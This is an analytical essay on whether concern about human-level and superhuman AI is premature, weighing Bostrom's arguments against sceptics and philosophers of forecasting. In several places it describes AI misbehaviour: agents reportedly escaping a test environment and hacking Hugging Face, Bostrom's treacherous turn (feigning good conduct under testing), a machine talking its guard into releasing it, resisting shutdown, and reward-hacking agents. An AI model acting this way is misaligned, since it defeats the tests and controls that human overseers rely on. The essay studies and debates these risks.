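# Is It Too Early to Worry About Human-Level and Superhuman AI?

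## What the claim that it is too early to worry says

Computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, governments disagree about whether it makes sense to worry now about artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or surpasses human beings. Some argue that it is too early because nobody understands the long-run future of technology well enough to say what such machines would be like, and that worrying about them today therefore achieves nothing useful. Others, most famously the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reply that the stakes are so high and preparation would take so long that this ignorance is a reason to start preparing early.

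The idea of superhuman AI is older than the dispute over whether to worry about it. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, according to CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, asked a panel of experts whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel doubted that they would, and also doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), reprints the panel's conclusions.

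### The terms

Human-level AI is a machine that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical skilled person. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean roughly the same thing. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every domain of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is neither. There is no universally agreed threshold for AGI or superintelligence, as NDTV noted in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), so a forecast of when either will arrive means little unless it is clear which definition it uses.

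An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition includes futures where people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, on a model or on probabilities. An insurer pricing car accident cover faces ordinary risk because she knows what can happen and roughly how often. Somebody in 1900 who tried to price insurance against the effects of computers would have had no list of possible outcomes.

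### The argument in three premises

People who say that it is too early to worry rarely set their reasoning out in steps. In its plainest form, which one can call the prematurity argument, it goes like this:

1. Nobody understands the long-run future of technology well.
2. Worry or action pays only when people understand its object well enough.
3. Human-level and superhuman AI belong to that poorly understood future.

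Therefore, concern about human-level and superhuman AI is premature.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of its premises, and different evidence bears on each. One can test the claim that nobody understands the long-run future by checking how often predictions made decades ahead were right, and by looking at the results of forecasting tournaments. Some philosophers also argue that parts of the future are unknowable in principle.

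Two kinds of evidence bear on whether we need to understand a risk before acting on it: decision models, which work out when starting early is better than waiting, and the history of technologies that prompted early warnings. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski describes one such warning in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei forced together hard enough will fuse and release 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, and the worry was that this reaction could sustain itself. Physicists at Los Alamos analyzed the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer, Cegłowski points out, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence.

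The case supports the second premise only in part. The calculation was useful because the physics it needed was already known. But the physicists took the worry seriously before they knew the answer, and they did the calculation because of it. The case better supports a weaker premise, that worrying is useful when people can study what they are worried about, even if they don't yet understand it.

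Measurements of current AI systems and expert opinion on where they are heading can test the third premise, the only one that can become false as time passes. If human-level AI is a few years away, it no longer belongs to the long-run future, whatever is true of the year 2100. But even two years before a technology arrives, the people building it may not understand it, and then the argument would still apply without the word "long-run".

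### Four claims that sceptics mix with it

Sceptics about AI risk often combine the prematurity argument with other claims. Yampolskiy sorts their objections into six categories. He is not neutral, since he likens some of the people he surveys to climate change deniers, but his sorting is useful because it lists "Too Far", "Superintelligence is Impossible", "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" as separate entries. Only the last of these comes close to the prematurity argument.

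The first argument concerns whether superintelligence is possible. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein made a confident claim about the future in November 2026, when the news site Common Dreams reported her as writing that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues from ignorance instead, saying that nobody has any idea how to create such machines or even knows whether they are possible. This is almost exactly the third premise. Newport then adds a forecast, that we are many key innovations away from superintelligence if it is possible at all.

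The claim that such AI is far off is also a forecast. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the French magazine *Le Point* that it is, as Clubic reported in *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*. He recalled that in the mid-2010s Silicon Valley thought the problem of self-driving cars was almost solved.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, argues that superintelligent AI would be harmless in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion. He rejects three ideas that he thinks the fear depends on: that intelligence is a measurable quantity that can be compared between machines and people, that machines can improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own. He thinks a superintelligent AI would just wait for input. To illustrate the limit on self-improvement,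 he imagines a browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. He improves it to one second and then to a tenth of a second, but it can never fetch the page before the user asks for it. So there is a limit, but the example doesn't show where it lies for intelligence, and it allows for a hundredfold improvement first.

Anyone who is confident in any of these three claims contradicts part of the argument that it is too early to worry. If nobody can foresee the long run, nobody can be sure that superintelligence is a century away or that it would do no harm.

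The complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is compatible with the claim that it is too early to worry, but doesn't depend on it. The Washington State broadcaster TVW reported both this complaint and a related one, that fear of doomsday could produce rules that favour tech giants over smaller competitors. In September 2026, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* made the complaint at length and argued that cyber disruption and economic upheaval should take priority in the near term. Because attention is scarce, this would be reasonable to say even if everybody understood the far future perfectly. The essay also grants that people are right to worry about the theoretical dangers of superintelligence.

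### Too early for what?

"Concern" covers at least three things: believing that the danger is real, doing research on it, and legislating against it. Believing that a danger may exist takes almost no resources. Research costs salaries and takes able people away from other problems. A law binds people who don't share the belief, and it can be hard to undo. How much understanding counts as "well enough" should therefore depend on which of the three someone proposes, and a person can coherently think it is time for a research programme but too early for a law.

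The computer scientist Michael Littman made a similar distinction in a 2015 interview. He had no objection to raising awareness and exploring the possibilities, but he thought that proposing specific safety mechanisms without an understanding of AGI was futile, like engineering airbags before anyone had the idea of a car. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the interview in a later survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*. In a 2016 report, the White House concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

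Kaplan applies the second premise to law when he objects to a ban on superintelligence. He argues that no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from today's systems or identifies the research that leads to one, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research. Satellite images of data centres would not help, since the same buildings are used to stream films and process shopping orders. This makes such a law seriously difficult to draft. In the same Persuasion essay, Kaplan still wants governments to make it a priority to build independent expertise that can monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful new systems. Someone very worried about superintelligence would ask for much the same thing as a first step.

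### From "too far off" to "no evidence"

Around 2015, the claim rested in large part on how far off such AI seemed. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also quote him as saying that the "future is so uncertain" that he preferred to work on clearer problems. As late as 2021, Yampolskiy put "Too Far" first on his list and described it as the view that superintelligence was hundreds if not thousands of years away.

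Such numbers are much harder to find in statements from 2026. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that matching human skills comprehensively would take years, if not decades. Both still describe human-level AI as distant, but the distance is now something like a working life or less. The case against worrying now relies more on a lack of evidence. Kaplan calls the arguments for doom "unsupported speculation". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He doesn't mind people discussing it as science fiction, but he thinks it is very harmful as the dominant discourse.

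Changing the claim from "not for centuries" to "there is no evidence" makes it harder to refute. The first version is a prediction, which progress can cast doubt on. Anyone who makes the second has to say what would count as evidence, and the two sides disagree widely about that.

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a library of AI models. Kaplan, writing the day after the news broke, took the incident as proof of his view. He wrote that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set the system a hacking task, and that the system finished the task and reported its results. Jordan blames bad engineering practices. The researcher Jacob Coxon called the attack a "warning shot", as Khaleej Times reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

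Much of the worry about advanced AI doesn't depend on a machine having a goal of its own, which is what Kaplan looks for and doesn't find. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, which the Live Science essay retells, a machine pursues a goal that a human could have set, making as many paper clips as it can, and converts the Earth and everyone on it into paper clips. Agents that break into another company to complete an assigned test are a small example of this pattern, so the incident counts for more than Kaplan allows. It is still very far from a catastrophe, and a better test environment might have prevented it.

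### Who says what in 2026

LeCun is probably the best-known sceptic. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both deeply concerned about AI's risks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline refers in the article to the incidents with rogue agents, which he considers "totally preventable". In Seoul on 12 October, he added that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to a Korean report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

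In November Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that cars still cannot fully drive themselves, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. That is a fair reply to Musk, since superintelligence means superiority in virtually all domains, but it leaves open how long the gap will last. LeCun opposes the worry, but he thinks he knows a good deal about where AI is going, and none of his reasons appeal to ignorance. He is therefore not a clear example of the prematurity argument, and Newport is a better one.

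On the other side, Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, on 8 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

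Jordan dismisses such resignations as moralizing performances by young people who already have their stock options. That seems to be wrong about Coxon's Anthropic shares, at least. Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that he said he left after four months, before any of them vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the pressure of the race would do later. His testimony is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

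Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly for the kind of world people end up in. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained AI self-improvement. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out his reasoning. In December 2024, AI models began to solve the hardest problems of a demanding American mathematics competition. Over the next two years, developers supplied the practical knowledge the models lacked, and strong coding and hacking abilities followed. Wang infers that the remaining gaps are in know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer in intelligence.

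Wang relied on an Anthropic mathematician's recent claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when Wang wrote. Even if it holds up, extending the result to every other field is an extrapolation, because mathematics has unusually clear standards of success.

Wang expresses urgency but does not call for legislation. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained in comments collected by Common Dreams that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that governments should step in. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September to prohibit the development of superintelligence. On 2 December, ten days after Wang's post, Sanders called AI a "national emergency".

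A few days later, a columnist cited that remark in TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*. He took one AI warning seriously, that AI might soon break the encryption that banks and governments depend on. He had seen no "convincing evidence" for the larger fear, though he added that he doesn't work in AI.

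## Bostrom's argument and how little forecasting it needs

Nick Bostrom has two arguments for worrying early, which people often treat as one. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), he argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would be very dangerous unless somebody had already worked out how to control it. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he argues that even a minute reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth an enormous amount. If either argument works, the second premise of the prematurity argument is false, because worrying about something can be worthwhile even when people understand it badly.

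Neither argument includes a date. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he is not claiming that a big breakthrough in AI is close, or that anyone can predict precisely when one will come. Brundage's (2015) review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the passage that comes closest to a forecast. Summarizing expert opinion, Bostrom gives human-level AI a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, but he adds that it could come considerably sooner or much later, with results ranging from extremely good to human extinction. From this he concludes only that the topic deserves a closer look.

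### Five steps without a date

The argument of the book goes roughly like this:

1. Machines far more intelligent than people are possible.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Whatever its final goal, such a machine would probably have reasons to stay switched on and to gather resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
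4. The first such machine might pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it.
5. Therefore, people need to know how to control such a machine before they build one.

The case that superhuman AI is possible rests mostly on the advantages computers have over brains. Engineers can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory. Bostrom also has to assume that research continues and that there is no ceiling near the human level. In 2015 Yoshua Bengio, who now worries about AI's risks, suspected there might be such a ceiling. Brundage quotes him as saying that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent, and that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity. Bengio thought nobody could do more than make informed guesses.

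The orthogonality thesis requires no forecast. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and that skill doesn't determine which goals someone has. Somebody as clever as Einstein could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. But the thesis is about what is possible, and developers may never build a superintelligent grass counter. Bostrom expects trouble anyway because it is very hard to state a goal that can't be achieved in some disastrous way. For example, a machine with the goal of making us smile could paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins.

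Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals would want many of the same means to achieve them. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis has a reason to turn the whole Earth into computing equipment, since more computing power makes a proof more likely. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't work on the proof while it is off. Bostrom thinks nearly any intelligent agent would want to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, become more intelligent, and acquire better technology and more resources. His argument assumes that future machines will pursue goals consistently and across many situations. Anyone who expects a superintelligent AI just to wait for input, as Jerry Kaplan does, rejects that assumption.

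Bostrom argues that control must come first because there would be no second chance. He opens the book with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their servant. Only one wants to work out how to tame an owl before they look for an egg, and the others think the search will be hard enough already. He argues that people can choose the goals of the first human-level machines, but that a superintelligent descendant would resist any attempt to change its goals. He doesn't trust physical isolation either, because a machine cut off from the internet could still talk its human guard into letting it out.

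Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive, but it does depend on other forecasts. He has to be roughly right about what kind of thing a superintelligence would be and how quickly it would pull ahead. Someone who thinks that nobody understands the long-run future can reasonably doubt both. But that doubt doesn't show that worrying is premature, because not knowing whether future machines will pursue goals single-mindedly is no reason to believe that they won't.

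### How fast the first machine could pull ahead

The step about a runaway lead needs much more forecasting than the others. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, and thinks it very likely to take months or years at most, and possibly only minutes, hours or days. His reasoning uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

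Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to get one more unit of intelligence.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one of Bostrom's models implies that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures assume that machine intelligence, I, has been doubling every 18 months while human engineers put in a constant effort, c. This requires recalcitrance to fall as 1/I, so that intelligence grows at the rate c × I. If the machine then adds an effort equal to its own intelligence, the rate becomes (c + I) × I. Thorstad's figures follow if we measure time from the point when the machine contributes as much as the engineers do.

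This result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the same self-improving machine would produce ordinary exponential growth. If it rose in proportion to the machine's intelligence, growth would be linear. So knowing that a machine can improve itself isn't enough to tell us whether to expect an explosion.

Bostrom cites the historical pace of hardware and software progress as evidence for the falling curve, according to an Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper. Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending so much more that research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Productivity also fell in medicine, where a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and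 less than one in the 2000s. Good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first, and an artificial researcher would face the same problem. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have also produced only linear improvements in performance.

Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research that ran ten times faster would still be startling, but he is disputing growth by factors of thousands. He objects that this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced extraordinary evidence, though he doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible.

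Other sceptics attack the same step. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that Bostrom's scenario requires an agent to get rapidly better at predicting its environment by modifying itself, and that under a Bayesian model of reasoning, this has important limits. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, says that "intelligence" names many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. On the other side, the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that growth can accelerate explosively even when returns to accumulated inputs diminish, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. A critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, *the limits to explosive growth*, objects that this result depends on some very large assumptions, including that the spread of knowledge fully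 offsets the diminishing returns.

Thorstad seems to have the stronger argument here, at least against takeoffs that last days or weeks. A slower takeoff makes it less likely that one machine gets beyond everyone's reach, and it gives people time to learn from mistakes. But it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would have the right goals.

### A hundred million lives

Bostrom's 2013 argument uses expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He starts with a future that he considers conservative. Humanity never leaves Earth, and a billion people live here at any one time for the next billion years. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by that much is therefore worth

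10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, a hundred million lives cost $500 billion. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures should be willing to pay up to that much for a change in risk that nobody could ever detect.

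The answer is proportional to each number. The table shows the expected lives saved for several estimates of how many people are still to come and for smaller reductions in risk. The estimates below the first row come from Thorstad.

| Expected future lives | Risk cut by 10⁻⁸ | Risk cut by 10⁻¹⁰ | Risk cut by 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's conservative case) | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
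| 10¹² (same case, 0.1% extinction risk per century) | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10¹¹ (same case, 1% risk per century) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ (demographic projection) | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 10⁹ (Bostrom's case, 20% risk per century) | 40 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The value of acting falls from a hundred million lives at the top left to less than a hundredth of a life at the bottom right.

Three of the rows include a risk per century because other dangers recur in every century, whereas Bostrom multiplies as if humanity would live out the full billion years once it escaped the present danger. If the chance of extinction is 20% per century, which is close to what several people worried about existential risk believe, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so saving it today adds only four centuries' worth of people. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity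 would need to reduce the risk per century to around two in a million. On Thorstad's model, a high risk per century makes any one reduction in risk less valuable, although people who think the present is very dangerous usually take that as a reason to spend more on reducing the danger.

In another paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the obvious reply that the danger might be temporary. In his analogy, if you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could expect a long life afterwards, it would make sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you might as well enjoy yourself. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century. If the period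 lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the dangerous period to be short. Carl Sagan, for example, hoped that humanity would grow wiser but gave few details. Yet in a footnote Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligent AI could end the period by putting civilization under a single body that could manage every other risk. This is a large omission where AI is concerned, because a world that survives the arrival of superintelligence might be much safer afterwards, or it might be ruled by something nobody can remove. Either outcome would make this danger unlike one that recurs every century.

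The demographic row comes instead from a projection based on birth rates, which have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that, if fertility worldwide settles at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. Thorstad presents this as the best scientific projection available, while admitting that it could be wrong. It leaves out minds that run on computers. And because it depends on knowing how many children people will want two thousand years from now, someone who thinks the long-run future is unknowable can't use it to refute Bostrom.

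Uncertainty about how many people will live in the future helps Bostrom's argument. Suppose you are 99% sure of the thirty billion and give his 10¹⁶ a 1% chance. The expected number of future lives is then about 10¹⁴, and his tiny reduction in risk is still worth a million of them, only a hundred times less than his own result. The figure falls to a few hundred lives only if you are much more than 99% sure that the future will be small.

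Some philosophers regard this as a defect in the method. In a case known as Pascal's mugging, a version of which Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to create as many happy lives as you like. You are nearly certain that he is lying, but however low a probability you give him, he can promise enough lives for the expected value to favour handing over the wallet. If Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk has the same structure, then either both arguments succeed or something is wrong with multiplying huge values by tiny probabilities. Philosophers call the willingness to accept whatever such calculations recommend "fanaticism".

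The usual reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny and rests on more than a stranger's word. Bostrom thinks human-level AI has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that extinction is one of the outcomes with a significant chance. But this answers only half of the objection, because the calculation depends on how much a given action lowers the risk, which might be very little even if the risk is large. Bostrom picks one millionth of one percentage point to show how small a reduction would be enough, and doesn't derive it from the effect of any action people could take.

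The calculation can be done without considering the far future. About eight billion people are alive today. If a research programme lowered the chance that AI kills all of them by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many with bed nets would cost $40 million. This comparison doesn't require Pascalian stakes or the ability to judge an act's consequences over millions of years, which philosophers of cluelessness doubt anyone has. Whether $40 million of research would lower the risk that much is an ordinary but difficult question. The huge numbers in the 2013 paper may have done Bostrom's cause some harm by making the case for worry seem to depend on them.

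### Whether a solution will come anyway

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence but still thinks we shouldn't be very concerned. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) divides unsolved technical problems into those we can reasonably expect to solve and those we can't, and he puts the control problem in the first group. When he was writing, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could yet build one that went 600, but it was reasonable to plan charging stations on the assumption that somebody soon would. But it would be foolish to start building cages for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that somebody will invent time travel.

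Agar also argues that Bostrom's thought experiments about escaping from boxes and outwitting guards show only that if a superintelligence formed the goal of wiping us out, we could do little to stop it. They don't show that it is likely to form that goal. Agar thinks it isn't, because of the order in which machines acquire abilities. Chess is easy for computers, but making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is hard. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it couldn't make and carry out a plan to go there. Since machines will become capable of acting in the world only gradually, he expects the first ones that do it well to be friendly.

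The point about the conditional is correct, and it is where Bostrom's argument needs the most support. The battery comparison is less convincing. Batteries improved because companies employed people to improve them and because a battery that failed a test did little harm. If we can expect a solution to the control problem, that is largely because somebody will be working on it, so the expectation is hardly a reason not to work on it. Agar's main objection is to delaying AI. He thinks the solution will come from progress in AI, so slowing AI down would postpone the solution too. Someone could accept this argument against a moratorium and still want much more safety research.

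Agar projects a trend in technology forward, so he isn't arguing from ignorance either. His projection would be illegitimate if the long-run future were as obscure as the prematurity argument requires.

### When good conduct proves nothing

Bostrom argues that good behavior in a closed test environment would not show that a machine is safe, because a machine with bad goals would have every reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. He calls this possibility the treacherous turn.

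In 2015 the philosopher John Danaher compared this reply to sceptical theism, a response to the problem of evil. Sceptical theists say that human minds are too limited to grasp God's reasons, so suffering that looks pointless to us may serve a purpose and is no evidence against God. Critics object that this proves too much, because if God may have hidden reasons for anything, we can't be confident that he isn't deceiving us about everything else. Danaher saw the same structure in the treacherous turn. If a machine may be hiding its aims, its good conduct isn't evidence that it is safe, and it is hard to see what would be. He thought this could be taken either as reducing the doomsayers' position to absurdity or as a further reason to join them.

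The comparison is a good one, and it shows a real danger, that worry about AI could become a belief that no observation can change. But it applies fully only if a scheming machine never reveals itself, because good behavior is no evidence of safety when a safe machine and a scheming one are equally likely to show it. If a scheming machine instead revealed itself in one test out of ten, its chance of passing a hundred independent tests would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, and a clean record would be very strong evidence of safety. The tests would have to be varied, and the machine must not be able to recognize them. A weaker machine would probably make more mistakes, which is a reason to start testing early.

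Unlike theists studying God, researchers studying AI can also look inside the system, though they can't yet interpret much of what they find. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that even current systems are difficult to interpret, and he grants that a system which wanted to disempower humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". Evidence about a machine's aims is therefore scarce, but people can fund research to get more of it, which they can't do for evidence about God's purposes.

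### From wanting power to taking over

Thorstad's 2026 paper is the most careful attack so far on instrumental convergence. He separates three claims that he thinks writers on AI risk conflate. The first is that power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The third, and the only one that implies a catastrophe, is that a wide range of agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

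He uses himself as an example of the gap. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Nearly everybody wants some money, few people will rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seriously aims to rule the world. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence goes from what would help an agent to what many agents are likely to pursue in a single sentence.

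To close the gap, a defender of Bostrom has to show that machines will have badly wrong goals, not just slightly wrong ones. A machine that valued green tea a little too highly would technically be misaligned but would threaten nobody. Many real machines have learned the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

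This experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Thorstad wants. It shows that the model can tell what people would object to, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows any machine to have that ability, however bad its goals. On Thorstad's own account, a machine with terrible aims would answer in the same way. Researchers now have a good deal of better evidence, which comes from what systems do when they have tools and a task.

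His treatment of the mathematics is stronger. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to show that most possible agents would avoid being turned off. In their simplest example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down for good. Each room leads to several further states, while shutdown leads only to itself. If every state has a reward, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms lead to more states where a high reward might land.

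Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it might count sheep. If there are enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the agent's values would lead it to Dreamland rather than the rooms. Either it is easy to divert a dangerous machine into counting sheep or, as Thorstad concludes, we can learn very little about what a machine will do by counting its options. In a parallel case, he gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list, most ways of shuffling the values would make him a criminal. But the number of crimes he could commit has almost no effect on the chance that he commits one, because the values he acquired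 in his upbringing were not random.

Training doesn't set a machine's values at random either, so the theorem alone isn't enough to support Bostrom's argument. Finding out whether training is as reliable as a decent upbringing requires studying trained machines. Thorstad concludes that the attention governments now give to existential risk from AI calls for a correspondingly strong argument, and he doesn't think there is one. That standard is reasonable for a law that restricts what people may build, but much too high for deciding whether to fund this research. The research would be worth funding even if the chance of catastrophic power-seeking were only a few per cent, and his paper doesn't show that it is lower.

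## Philosophical arguments that the far future cannot be known well enough

Thorstad disputes particular steps in Bostrom's reasoning, and better evidence could in principle answer his objections. Other philosophers argue that no amount of evidence would tell us enough about the distant future. If they are right, the first premise of the prematurity argument, that nobody understands the long-run future well, will always be true.

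### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper directed his argument against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its later stages. In the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, he conceded that the book itself showed only that historicism was a poor method. But he had since refuted it, he wrote, "for strictly logical reasons", as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him. The refutation is short:

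1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper defends the second premise by arguing that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow, because then they would already have discovered it. For example, someone in 1800 who could explain exactly how a transistor works would have invented the transistor.

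This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but less so about whether somebody will make it. The mathematicians checking the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't know their verdict in advance, but it is fairly safe to predict that they will reach one. Agar's forecast that somebody would soon build a longer-range electric car was the same kind of prediction.

How much Popper's argument matters for AI therefore depends on how much people still have to discover, which the argument itself can't establish. If Newport is right that superintelligence is many key innovations away, any date for it is a guess about ideas nobody has had yet. But if Wang is right that the remaining gaps are mostly know-how and "plumbing", the forecast is more like estimating when a half-built factory will open.

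Popper thought his argument still allowed social scientists to predict what will happen under given conditions. Elsewhere in the book, he contrasts the forecast that a typhoon is coming with the forecast that a shelter will survive a typhoon only if people build it in a certain way. The second is useful even if you have no idea when the next typhoon will arrive. According to an article in Mises Wire, some defenders of Marx rely on a similar distinction, saying that Marx described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions.

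Bostrom's main claim resembles the forecast about the shelter. If people build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, it will be very dangerous unless they have already worked out how to control it. Whether they will have done so is a question about the growth of knowledge, which Bostrom leaves open. Agar says the solution will come in time, so Popper's argument is more of a problem for Agar's reassurance than for Bostrom's warning.

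But a claim can be of a kind that Popper allows and still be poorly supported. Engineers know how shelters behave in storms because they have built many and seen some collapse, but they have no such experience with superintelligence because nobody has built one.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

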